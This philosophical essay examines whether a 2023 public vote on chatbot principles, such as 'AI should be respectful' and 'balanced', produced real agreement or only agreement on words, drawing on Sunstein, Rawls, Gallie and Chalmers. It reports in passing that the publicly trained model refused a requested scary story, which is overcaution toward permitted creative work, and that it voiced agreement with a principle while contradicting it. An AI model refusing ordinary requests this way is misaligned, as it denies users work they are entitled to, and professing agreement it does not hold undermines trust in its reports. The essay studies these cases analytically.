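# Incompletely theorized agreement and whether publicly endorsed value words have determinate meanings

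## How did words such as "respectful" and "balanced" become instructions to an AI system?

In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations on AI, asked about a thousand American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on each other's, and one of the rules they endorsed was "AI should be respectful". Researchers then reworded the winning rules as instructions and trained a language model on them.

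Hardly anybody is against respect, so it is unsurprising that the rule did well, but it is much harder to say what the voters wanted the chatbot to do. Suppose a user shows it a hopeless business plan. Some people think respect means telling her the truth, and others think it means going easy on her. If the voters split like that, they may have agreed on the wording of the rule but not on a value, and there may be no fact about what "the public" meant by it. Lawyers have long had versions of this worry about statutes, and political philosophers have had them about constitutions. The 2023 experiment is a good place to start because its organisers published so much of what happened between the vote and the finished chatbot.

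The vote mattered because of Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic developed to steer a language model with a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. Until then, Anthropic's employees had compiled the list themselves, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's post announcing the public experiment, concedes that developers have an "outsized role" in selecting the values, and a public vote looked like a way to reduce that role.

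### The vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a paper with the same title as the post, describes the design. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without that screen had produced a lot of junk. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people post short statements and vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on other people's. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start. "AI should be respectful" is not among them, so presumably a participant wrote it.

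Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a list of principles cannot satisfy, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. They rewrote some clumsy statements instead of deleting them, and 275 statements remained. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, though the published average is 34. By either figure, a typical participant voted on only around one in seven of the 275 statements. Nobody voted on the finished constitution.

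Participants also saw no examples of model behaviour. Huang and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that they could have shown some, to tie abstract principles to results. A person who pressed "Agree" beside "AI should be respectful" was therefore responding only to that statement.

To pick the winners, the researchers did not simply count heads. Polis places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted and then looks for clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked every statement by its *group-aware consensus*, or GAC, which is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with the statement, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

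GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Suppose that 95 per cent of group A and 92 per cent of group B agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.87. The effective threshold was 0.723, so the statement is included. If 90 per cent of group A but only 60 per cent of group B agree, the score is 0.54 and the statement fails. If group A is the larger group, nearly 80 per cent of all participants support the failed statement. The multiplication is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one.

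These percentages are made up for illustration. Neither probability can be higher than 1, so a statement can only reach 0.723 if estimated agreement is at least 72.3 per cent in each group. In the real vote, "AI should be respectful" got in, so it had at least that much estimated support in both groups.

The researchers set the threshold to get a certain number of ideas, not from a theory of how much agreement makes a rule legitimate. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and wanted the public one to contain the same number, partly for a fair comparison and partly because they were unsure that the training would work on a very different list. They went down the ranking until they had 95 ideas, and the score at that point was 0.723. The median score was 0.70.

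### Does this kind of vote favour vague statements?

A vague statement may win agreement more easily because people can each read their own version into it, while a specific one gives some of them a reason to object. Two statements rejected from the constitution suggest this. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences, and the other would have had it put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of agreement across the two groups, yet the finished list includes instructions to encourage "the common good between humans" and to respect "human autonomy". People supported both values but disagreed when a statement ranked one above the other.

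However, some fairly specific rules passed, including one that requires the model to identify itself as an AI and another that forbids responses that show users how to harm themselves. A few hand-picked cases are not enough to settle the question.

People who run such votes share the suspicion. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) say that agreement across a divide is usually easier to find on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on concrete ones. They present this as a problem for future work, not as a result.

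Three of the same researchers later helped to test the idea, and it did badly. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measure a statement's ambiguity by how much people disagree about what it permits. They had a language model play a range of stakeholders, typically 30, and judge whether each statement permitted or prohibited each of several dozen cases. If x is the average verdict on a case, from 0 for "prohibits" to 1 for "permits", the disagreement score is 4x(1 − x). The score is 0 when everybody agrees, 0.36 for a 90–10 split and 1 for an even split. A statement's ambiguity is its average score across the cases.

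They then tested whether ambiguous statements got more cross-group support in four sets of real Polis votes, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They measured support by the agreement rate in whichever group liked the statement less, which they report closely tracks the product of the two groups' rates. Ambiguous statements did not get significantly more support in any of the four sets. In a separate British dataset, where an AI system drafted compromise statements for small groups, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements and more people slightly agreed or stayed neutral, while the share who disagreed barely changed.

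This is decent evidence against the suspicion, but it has limits. The raters were simulated, and their rankings matched those of real people only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48) in the one domain Dong and colleagues checked, a set of 20 university speech policies. The analysis is correlational. It also leaves out the 2023 votes on chatbot rules, and a proposal about taxi regulation is quite different from "AI should be respectful". The claim that the 2023 filter favoured vague statements is therefore still a hypothesis, and the closest test so far has gone against it. Huang and colleagues released their voting data, so others can run the test on the 2023 votes.

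### From public statements to principles

The winning statements were repetitive, and the researchers did not want an idea to count for more just because several people had submitted it. So three researchers independently merged similar statements, then settled their differences by discussion.

Merging public statements changed some of their content. Principle 23, on balance, combines three statements. The first was a request for "objective information expressing all sides to a question or political disagreement", the second was for the AI to present all sides of a situation, and the third was for "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum". Under the merged wording, which nobody voted on, the model should prefer the answer that "most provides balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". This leaves out the political spectrum. Someone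 who wanted equal treatment for Republicans and Democrats had not necessarily asked for all sides of every situation, which could include the view that the moon landing was a hoax.

The public statement "AI should be respectful" had no near-duplicates to merge with, but it still had to be reworded. Constitutional AI compares responses, so its principles are usually written as instructions for choosing between them. The researchers put each statement into a template and tried to change as little as possible. "AI should be respectful" became principle 8, "Choose the response that is most respectful", though "most respectful" may not require the same thing as "respectful". Anthropic considered keeping the public's wording and asking for the response most consistent with the original statement, but decided against it because the format differed from the one it knew to work.

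Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own choices about the selection rule, the merging and the rewording could have made the principles a worse record of what the public wanted.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists all 75 principles. Principle 70 requires good manners "in every scenario", but principle 72 requires the model to go along with the conversation "without filter". Principle 74 requires the "most acceptable" response, without further qualification. The principles are not ranked, and the researchers say they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

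### From a principle to a training signal

Training starts with a large collection of prompts like those users type, each with two candidate responses. A language model called the *feedback model* picks the response that better fits a principle from the constitution. A preference model is trained on many of these choices and learns to score responses. The chatbot is then trained to produce responses that score well.

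So the chatbot receives higher scores for the sort of response the grader preferred when the instruction mentioned respect, but it never receives a definition of the word. The grader picks one response from each pair, even when "most respectful" gives it very little basis for choosing, and a different grader might have picked the other one.

A principle also has little effect without relevant prompts. Anthropic used the same prompts for the public constitution as for its own and later called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts. For example, a model can't learn much from a rule about people with disabilities if none of the prompts involve disability.

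### What the training changed

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the 75 public principles, and the Standard model used Anthropic's 58. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and human raters found them about equally helpful. Their harmlessness scores differed by 22 points, which was only just statistically significant, but it is unclear which model was more harmless because the paper's text and table label the scale in opposite ways. The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, a difference Anthropic called "clear but small".

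None of these tests measures whether the model follows the principles. Huang and colleagues state that they have no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on how to write and evaluate constitutions, reported that whether such a model follows a specific principle "has yet to be investigated".

Huang and colleagues did some probing by hand. In one exchange, they asked both models whether they agreed with a principle from the public list, which favours the response least likely to offer information without high confidence that it is valid. The Public model agreed that accuracy should be a high priority, but added that withholding or qualifying information "simply due to lower confidence" could limit transparency, which is close to the opposite of the principle. The researchers recorded this as agreement. If a language model can say it agrees with a principle and then reject its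 content, its stated agreement is poor evidence of anything else. People probably do something similar at times.

"Balanced" also had curious effects. The Public model declined to give an opinion on political survey questions more often than the Standard model did, which the researchers attributed to the principles about impartiality. On questions that evidence can settle, the Public model was more forthcoming. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. Perhaps people who voted for balance had this behavior in mind, though someone who wanted to hear both political sides may not have wanted a model that avoids political questions.

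### What it would take for a principle to have an answer

Words such as "respectful", "balanced" and "fair" are *value words*, because they both describe and evaluate conduct. Someone who calls a reply respectful describes what it is like and counts that in its favour.

The difficulty with such words appears when someone has to apply them to a case. The researchers asked both models for a very scary story about death. The Standard model told one, but the Public model apologised and declined. The researchers connect the refusal with principle 52, which calls for the response that is "least scary". The judgement that principle 52 favours declining is an *application* of the principle, meaning a judgement about whether the principle favours a given response in a given case.

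Whether the AI was right to refuse the ghost story depends on what people meant when they voted against scary AI. They might have meant that the AI should not menace people, in which case it can write a ghost story for someone who asks for one. Or they might have meant that it should not produce frightening material at all, in which case the refusal was correct. Each of these is a *reading* of the principle, an understanding definite enough to settle how it applies. The voters may have had either reading, a mixture of the two, or nothing so definite.

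A principle is *determinate* for a case if there is a correct answer about how it applies there, even if nobody knows that answer. People can disagree about a question that has a right answer, such as the date of a historical event, so disagreement over the ghost story would not by itself show that principle 52 is indeterminate. A principle can also be determinate for one case and not for another. Whatever "respectful" means, a response that insults the user for asking about bus times is not the most respectful one available.

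### A list from 2023, and an argument that outlived it

The models from the experiment are long obsolete, and bare one-line principles are no longer the only way to write such documents. Anthropic's post *Claude's Constitution* already described the list its employees had drawn up as unfinished and said the company expected to revise it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains that it gives each of its public rules a level of authority, adds guidance for grey areas, and prints sample prompts with one response that complies and another that does not. It also says that "Be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure".

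Public votes on short sentences are also still in use. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* framework lets any group write a constitution for an AI model using Polis and group-aware consensus. Its sample rule is that the AI should "understand and respect local cultural norms".

Votes of this kind invite a sceptical argument, which is short enough to state in full:

1. The public agreed only on words.
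2. So nothing settles what the public meant.
3. So whoever applies the words decides what they require.

If this is right, the public approved only the word "respectful" in 2023, and a grader that Anthropic supplied determined what counted as respectful chatbot behavior.

The argument has some merit, and Huang and colleagues themselves grant that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it. But clicking "Agree" doesn't show how a voter would implement a principle, so the first step is a guess until someone investigates what voters had in mind. It may also underestimate vague agreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher John Rawls both described real agreements that leave deep disagreements in place. The second step assumes that if people apply a word differently, they can't all be using a word that has a correct application, which many philosophers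 of language would deny. The third step resembles the mistaken inference that, because a referee has to apply the rules of football, a goal is whatever the referee says it is.

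## What kind of agreement is a vote for a vague principle?

People often agree on a principle and then disagree about what it requires, which does not show that their agreement was fake. In his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) asked how law is possible in a society whose members disagree sharply about basic values. He answered that they can often get by without settling those disagreements. For example, two judges can send the same man to prison even if one thinks prison exists to deter crime and the other thinks criminals deserve it.

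Sunstein calls agreements of this sort *incompletely theorized*. To theorize a subject completely, in his sense, someone must accept both a general theory and the steps that lead from it to a conclusion about a particular case. Hardly anyone does this on any subject, so almost every agreement leaves out some part of that reasoning, and which part is missing matters a good deal.

### Three ways to leave an agreement unfinished

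People sometimes agree on a general principle but disagree about how it applies. They know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or they favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement *incompletely specified*. Legislators reach it when they require regulations to be "feasible" or to provide "a margin of safety" without saying what that involves. This leaves the details to people who were not party to the agreement. The drafters of the new constitutions in Eastern Europe, where Sunstein had advised several governments, reached the same kind of agreement on many abstract provisions.

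People fiercely dispute whether abortion is murder, but their agreement about murder is still real. Both sides think it is murder to shoot a shopkeeper for the money in his till, and they agree on a huge number of other cases and dispute only a few. If half of them used "murder" for killing and the other half used it for rudeness, they would have no agreement about murder, even if they all condemned what they called "murder".

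People can also agree on a mid-level principle while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases. They may accept that the government must not discriminate by race without sharing a theory of equality or agreeing whether a prison may segregate inmates when racial tensions are severe. Sunstein's other example is the rule that the government may restrict speech only if it can show a clear and present danger. Some people support this rule because of its consequences and others because of individual rights, and they may still disagree about whether it protects a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

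He is most interested, however, in agreement on outcomes, where people agree about who wins a case and about a fairly modest reason for the result, but not about the deeper theory. Everyone can accept that the speed limit is 60 miles an hour and that Jones broke it without having much of a theory of punishment. When several judges declined to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the American abortion decision that the Supreme Court has since overruled, one might have cared about precedent, another about women's equality, and another about privacy.

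The United States Sentencing Commission reached such an agreement when its seven members had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but there was no evidence linking small changes in sentences to changes in crime. So the members did without a theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past, with explanations for particular departures. Sunstein admires this, though he admits that the old sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, in which case the members agreed on a bad outcome.

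Sunstein uses the example of endangered species to show that people can support a rule for different reasons. They agree that the law should protect such species, but some believe that we have obligations to nature, others care about stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine. These different reasons can also lead people to apply the rule differently. Someone who cares only about medicines might be content to keep a few frozen samples of a rare beetle and build on its habitat, while someone who thinks we have obligations to the beetle would be appalled. The two may believe that they agree completely until somebody proposes to build there.

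Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, recommends that people who disagree move towards particulars. Judges who can't agree on an abstraction should look for something narrower they can agree on. The people who voted on rules for a chatbot, however, had only abstract principles to agree on.

### Agreement from different starting points

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, John Rawls (1987) seeks agreement on more than individual verdicts. He starts from what he calls the fact of pluralism, that free people go on holding incompatible religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. A government could unite them behind one doctrine only by oppression, so he looks for a *political conception of justice*, a set of ideals and principles for a society's main institutions that does not depend on any one of these doctrines. An *overlapping consensus* exists when people who hold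 opposing doctrines all endorse such a conception, each for their own reasons.

A follower of Kant might support freedom of conscience because she values autonomy, and a follower of Mill because he values individuality. Religious believers can support it too. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls ([1993] 2005) holds that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam can support constitutional democracy, although their authority comes from a church or a sacred text.

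Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, which is roughly a truce. Suppose two religious factions tolerate each other only because neither is strong enough to win. If one becomes strong enough, it no longer has a reason to be tolerant. An overlapping consensus should survive this change because it is "moral both in its object and grounds", meaning that people agree on a conception of justice and support it because they think it right. If a Kantian's party wins a large majority, she still has her reason to protect other people's freedom of conscience.

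For Rawls, citizens can disagree to some extent about justice itself, as well as about religion and philosophy. In a 1998 letter to his editor, printed in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, he said that the book was about a family of reasonable liberal conceptions of justice. His own conception, justice as fairness, was only one of them, though many readers had thought it was the book's subject.

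| Kind of agreement | Where people agree | Where they differ or have no view |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely specified agreement | A general principle, such as racial equality | What it requires in particular cases, such as affirmative action |
| Agreement on a mid-level principle | A narrower principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government | The theory behind the principle, and also its application to particular cases |
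| Agreement on outcomes | The result of a case and a modest reason for it | The general theory that would justify the result |
| Overlapping consensus | A political conception of justice, or a family of such conceptions | The religious, philosophical and moral doctrines behind their support |

In a footnote to the lectures, Sunstein says that his idea and Rawls's are both meant to produce stability among people with different outlooks, but are "far from the same". Sunstein is interested in people who agree on individual cases but disagree on general principles. He says Rawls is more interested in people who disagree on particulars but agree on abstractions, which they can then use for political purposes. Sunstein grants that this happens too, and he does not try to work out all the relations between the two ideas.

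The contrast is useful but a bit too neat. In an overlapping consensus, people mainly disagree about the meaning of life, the existence of God and the foundations of morality, none of which is more particular than a conception of justice. So in both ideas, people disagree about the deepest questions and agree about something less deep. But the agreement can be much smaller for Sunstein, who allows it to be a single verdict, than for Rawls, who requires a set of principles that can guide a whole society.

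### Where the vote belongs

At first sight, the vote for "AI should be respectful" is an incompletely specified agreement. The principle is general, and the participants did not judge any cases. Some would want the chatbot to be frank about the user's hopeless business plan, and others would want it to be gentle. They resemble people who all condemn murder but disagree about abortion.

One could also reasonably call the vote an agreement on a mid-level principle, since the voters presumably had different reasons for wanting a respectful chatbot, and some may have had no reason in mind. I doubt the label matters much.

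 Sunstein says that terms such as "high" and "low-level" are comparative, like "big" and "old", and both labels leave the applications open.

The vote is not enough to justify either label, though. In an incompletely specified agreement, people share a principle but do not agree on how it applies, and the organisers did not record whether either was true of the voters. Pressing "Agree" is also compatible with two other possibilities. Most voters might have judged the business plan in the same way, which would make their agreement more complete than it looks. Or they might have had only the sentence in common, which would make it a *verbal agreement*, where people assent to the same words but understand them differently.

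People can agree that murder is wrong and still disagree about abortion, so a sceptic who finds that voters disagree about the business plan has not yet shown that they agreed only on words. But a defender of the vote can't answer the sceptic just by calling it an incompletely specified agreement, because that assumes the voters shared a principle, which the sceptic doubts.

The 75 principles in the public constitution differ in kind. The rule that the model must identify itself as an AI is much closer to an agreement on outcomes. One voter may support it because she values honesty and another because he is afraid of scams, but both know what they want to happen when a user sincerely asks whether she is talking to a person. Some cases are still awkward, such as when a user asks the chatbot to play a human character in a story. Even so, it is much less plausible that the public agreed only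 on words for this rule than for the one about respect.

### Do the virtues of vague agreement carry over?

Sunstein claims seven advantages for incompletely theorized agreements on particular cases. Most of them depend on the agreement being about a particular case, so they do not apply to a vote for a vague principle.

The most obvious advantage of incompletely theorized agreement is that people can reach a decision despite their disagreements. For example, judges who will never share a theory of equality can agree that a particular plaintiff should win. A vote for "respectful" lacks this advantage because it doesn't settle what the chatbot should say about the business plan. The voters might disagree about that without finding out, and somebody still has to decide.

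Sunstein's point about mutual respect applies only partly to a vote for a vague principle. He thinks judges should not attack one another's deepest commitments if they can decide a case without doing so. He compares them with ordinary people who agree not to talk much about, say, the Middle East, out of regard for each other's convictions. A vague principle also spares people a fight. But people who avoid a subject know they disagree about it, whereas a participant who voted for "respect" may not have known that anyone understood the word differently. If she didn't know, it is hard to credit her with restraint.

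He also thinks narrow rulings are easier on the losers, who "lose a decision, but not the world" and may win next time. A voter who wanted frankness and gets a chatbot that flatters people has also lost, but nobody has told her, and she has no ruling to read and no obvious way to argue for a different result in the next case.

Two more advantages depend on actual cases. Sunstein distrusts grand theories because people value many different things, and he thinks that we usually have to look at the details of a dispute to see which of them are at stake. The participants in 2023 had no dispute to examine. He also points out that agreements on outcomes suit a legal system that treats past decisions as fixed, but the participants had no past decisions to respect.

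The remaining two carry over fairly well. Incompletely theorized agreements suit people with little time, and someone casting about 38 votes on a website is unlikely to work out a theory of respect. They also leave room for moral change. Sunstein's example is the law of equality, in which a comparison that seems natural at one time can seem bizarre later. A general word may allow for such change even better than a ruling does, because "AI should be respectful" can stay the same while ideas about the respectful way to address a stranger change.

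Sunstein recommends modesty about theory to judges because they sit on panels with people who disagree with them, have many cases to decide and lack a democratic mandate. He sees no similar taboo in democratic politics, where he thinks abstractions rightly play a large role, so it would be unfair to blame the voters for not behaving like judges. Most of his seven advantages do not apply to the vote, but it may have been valuable for other reasons.

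### Agreeing on enough to get started

Sunstein (2000), in *Constitutional Agreements Without Constitutional Theories*, gives abstract agreement a more important role. He argues that people who disagree about so much can make a constitution partly because they can agree on formulations such as "freedom of speech" and "equality under the law". Drafters might never finish if they first had to decide whether freedom of speech protects a racist march. Agreeing on the abstraction lets them adopt a constitution, and it already rules out some things, such as jailing people merely for criticising the president.

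This is a decent defence of the public constitution. The participants could not have discussed every conversation a chatbot might have. A vote for respect still has some value because it rules out a chatbot that sneers at its users, even if nobody knows what respect requires in the case of the business plan.

The defence is incomplete, however, because a constitution also needs agreement on particulars. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, says that agreements on abstract formulations are crucial to making a constitution, while agreements on particular doctrines and practices are crucial to life under one. Once a country has adopted "freedom of speech", its judges argue about marches, libels and obscene films, and in time they agree on many results. After the 2023 vote, no group of people with different views worked through conversations and agreed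 on what respect required in each. A feedback model judged the responses instead.

Legislators who write "feasible" into a statute can also see that an agency will have to work out what is feasible, whereas someone who votes on a one-line rule for a chatbot may well suppose that the line is the whole rule. Agreement was less urgent too, since Anthropic already had a constitution and could have trained its model without the public. Still, if the aim was to give the public a say, an abstract agreement may be a reasonable first step, provided that someone then works out what it requires in particular cases.

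### Can there be an overlapping consensus on a word?

Rawls's overlapping consensus also unites people who disagree deeply, so it may seem to offer a defense of the vote. He designed the idea for the basic institutions of a democracy, which are very different from a chatbot's manners, but we can still ask whether the vote had the same structure.

One problem is that people in an overlapping consensus support the same thing for different reasons, whereas the worry about "respectful" is that voters supported different things. The Kantian and the follower of Mill may agree entirely that the state must not close a mosque, but explain why differently. The two voters who disagree about the business plan may want a respectful chatbot for exactly the same reason, that users deserve decent treatment, and still want opposite replies.

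A political conception of justice also has content. Rawls says it consists of ideals, principles and standards, and should put a society's political values in some order. Citizens use it to examine together whether their institutions are just, citing reasons that the conception specifies. A word alone can't do this. If a thousand people endorsed "AI should be glimmerish", each with a private guess at what it meant, they would share a slogan but have no way to argue about it.

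"Respectful" comes closer than "glimmerish" to what Rawls requires, because it singles out some reasons and excludes others. The voter who wants frankness can say that flattery treats the user like a child, and the voter who wants gentleness can say that a blunt verdict humiliates her. Each can see that the other is talking about respect. If a third person said that the chatbot should praise the plan because happy customers renew their subscriptions, both could reply that this has nothing to do with respect. But singling out reasons is only part of what Rawls requires, and neither the word nor the public constitution, whose principles have no ranking, settles how to weigh frankness against gentleness.

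A defender might answer that frankness and gentleness belong to two conceptions of respect, and that an overlapping consensus could include both, just as it can include a family of conceptions of justice, such as justice as fairness and its liberal rivals. This seems right in principle, but Rawls limits which conceptions of justice belong to the family. They must be liberal and reasonable, and people must reasonably think that these conceptions satisfy what he calls the criterion of reciprocity, which is roughly that citizens offer one another terms that others could accept as free and equal people. A citizen can therefore say that some proposals fall outside the family.

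Nobody set such limits for respect. Some voters may have thought that a respectful chatbot never contradicts a user's religion, and others that it corrects a user whenever she is wrong. To decide whether both count as readings of "respect", one would have to know which readings the voters had and whether these had enough in common for the voters to argue with one another about a case.

The voters' reasons are just as unclear. Rawls uses "free and willing agreement" to mean agreement that people's considered convictions support after due reflection, and a quick click on a website is poor evidence of that. The vote was not a modus vivendi either, because the participants did not bargain with anyone or give anything up. An overlapping consensus on respect is possible if people share an idea of respect that they would still endorse on reflection, but the consensus can't rest on the word alone,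 and the participants were asked only about the word.

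## How can agreement on a value be told from agreement on a word?

Philosophers have several ways to tell whether people share a value or only a word. They designed most of them for arguments in which people use the same word but reach opposite conclusions, whereas people who vote for a principle all reach the same conclusion. An invented electorate makes it easier to see how the methods apply to voters.

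Three equal-sized blocs of voters endorse the principle that the chatbot should be balanced. Bloc E wants it to give each side of a question equal space. Bloc V wants each side's space to be proportional to the evidence for it, and bloc O wants it to be proportional to public opinion. The chatbot can give response X or Y to each of four questions, and voters prefer the response that gives the first side a share of the space closer to their ideal. All the figures are invented percentages.

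| Case | First side | Evidence for it | Public support for it | Its space in X | Its space in Y | E prefers | V prefers | O prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vaccines do not cause autism | 99 | 85 | 50 | 95 | X | Y | Y |
| 2 | Genetically modified food is safe | 95 | 40 | 50 | 90 | X | Y | X |
| 3 | One side of a tax question | 50 | 70 | 50 | 75 | X | X | Y |
| 4 | One side of an evenly divided question | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | X | X | X |

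In case 2, for example, V's ideal share for the first side is 95 per cent. Y is 5 points away from this and X is 45, so V prefers Y. O's ideal is 40 per cent, which is 10 points from X and 50 from Y, so O prefers X. E's ideal is always 50 per cent, so E always prefers X. Although every voter pressed "Agree", any two blocs disagree in two of the four cases, and all three agree only in case 4.

### A shared concept or a shared word?

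Some disagreements about cases are about the facts, not the meaning of "balanced". Suppose one voter in bloc V has read an alarming article and thinks the evidence for the safety of modified food is only 60 per cent. That is 10 points from X and 30 from Y, so she prefers X, while the rest of her bloc prefers Y. She and her bloc have the same idea of balance, and a food scientist could settle their disagreement.

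E and V disagree more deeply, because they would still choose differently if they agreed on all the evidence. But they might share a concept of balance. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished the *concept* of justice from particular *conceptions* of it. People with different conceptions can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. This is the concept they share. A conception adds an account of which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper, and people can go on disagreeing about that.

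The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the same distinction to explain how someone can mean more than he has in mind. A father who tells his children to treat people fairly is thinking of some examples. If his daughter later convinces him that a practice he had never considered is unfair, he can say that his instruction covered it all along. He may even admit that one of his own examples was wrong, because he had asked his children to be fair rather than to follow his opinions about fairness.

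E, V and O might be related in this way. They could all say that each side of a question should get the space it is due, but disagree about whether a side is due space simply because it is a side, because it has good evidence, or because many people believe it.

Another voter might like "balanced" in the way people call a friend balanced. She wants a level-headed chatbot that neither gushes nor scolds. If X and Y are equally calm, she has no preference between them in any of the four cases. She endorsed the same sentence as everyone else, but she agrees with bloc V only on the word.

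Counting how often people make the same choices can overstate or understate how much meaning they share. V and O both choose Y in case 1, but for different reasons, and two members of bloc V can make opposite choices in case 2 for the same reason. An experiment that records only choices can therefore show that people apply a word differently, but not whether they differ in their conceptions, their concepts or their beliefs about food.

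### When is a word contested, and when is it merely confused?

People have argued for centuries about what counts as democracy without settling the question. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, thinks that some concepts inevitably involve their users in endless disputes about how to use them properly, and that these disputes can still be genuine and reasonable. On his view, a long dispute about democracy need not mean that people have different things in mind and should use different words.

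His main example is an imaginary sport, something like skittles. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. The sport has no points or judges. The champions are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters insist that theirs does. The supporters also try to convince one another about what good play consists of.

Gallie uses this example to list the conditions for an *essentially contested concept*. The concept must credit something with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently, and must be open to unpredictable change. People who use the concept must also know that others use it differently, and have some appreciation of the standards those others apply.

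He then raises a good objection to his own account, that a confused word might meet all these conditions. Perhaps the supporters are under a persistent delusion that the teams are playing the same game, when one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. If so, the supporters need two words and have nothing to contest.

To answer the objection, he adds a common *exemplar*. Suppose every team developed its style by imitating one admired team of the past, or a tradition of such teams, and all accept that this was how to play the game. The fast bowlers admired its speed and the straight bowlers its aim. The teams then have a common subject, because each claims to be carrying on the same achievement. He also requires that the rivalry plausibly sustains or improves the achievement, as when the fast team gets better by trying to win over the straight team's supporters.

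Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the exemplar as the key to the theory and complains that other interpreters downplay or dismiss it. The exemplar is the part that matters most for the vote, because it can distinguish two groups who disagree about balance from two groups who merely use the same word.

Suppose we asked each bloc for its best example of a balanced discussion. If all three named the same broadcaster, and E praised it for hearing both sides, V for checking their claims and O for reflecting what the country thought, they would resemble Gallie's teams. But E might name a courtroom where both lawyers get equal time, V a good encyclopaedia, and O a parliament where bigger parties get more time to speak. The voter who wants a calm chatbot might name an even-tempered aunt. Such different examples would be some reason to think that they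 had different achievements in mind.

The exemplar is a rather imprecise tool, though. Gallie admits that art has had several independent traditions, and his exemplar for democracy is a long history of revolts and reforms against inequality. If an exemplar can be that loose, E, V and O could probably find one, perhaps in the old advice to hear the other side. *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, a later study, calls Gallie's original thesis unclearly articulated and highly controversial.

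Gallie's account of how people change their minds may be more useful. A fine performance by the fast team can win over a wavering supporter of another team, and Gallie thinks this conversion can be reasonable even if no one else is persuaded. Firmer supporters can still see that the performance counts for something. One could look for the same effect among the blocs by showing case 1 to a voter in bloc E and pointing out that X spends half its length on the claim that vaccines cause autism. If she feels some pressure to revise her idea of balance, or at least sees why someone would, she and V have something in common to argue about. The voter who wants a calm chatbot would find the point irrelevant.

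Even if "balanced" is essentially contested, the vote was not a contest of the kind Gallie describes, in which disputants know they have opponents and learn from them. Blocs E and V had no occasion to improve each other's idea of balance.

### What survives if the word is banned?

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require knowing the word's history. He begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being to the north of the squirrel, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

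Chalmers roughly defines a verbal dispute as one that arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His test is to ban the word and see whether the parties can find a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute was not wholly verbal. Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find it hard to state any disagreement about Pluto without the word "planet".

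Chalmers notes in passing that agreement can also be verbal, and we can reverse his test to detect such cases. We bar the word and look for a sentence that the parties still *agree* about and that was part of their original agreement.

The ban on "balanced" should extend to obvious substitutes such as "even-handed". E then says that each side should get the same space, V that a side's space should match the evidence for it, and O that it should match the side's public support. They now disagree about how to divide the space, but by this test they had agreed on more than a word, because two parts of their agreement survive.

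All three blocs can accept that a side should not get more space because the company that made the chatbot favours it. E's rule depends only on the number of sides, V's only on the evidence and O's only on public opinion, so the company's preferences make no difference under any of them. The blocs can also accept that two sides with equal evidence and equal public support should get equal space. This settles case 4, where Y gives everything to one side. A chatbot that pushed its owner's politics would violate the principle as all three blocs understand it.

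They do not agree on enough to settle cases 1 to 3, so their agreement is partly verbal. They share two modest rules about balance, but the sentence they endorsed suggested that they agreed on much more.

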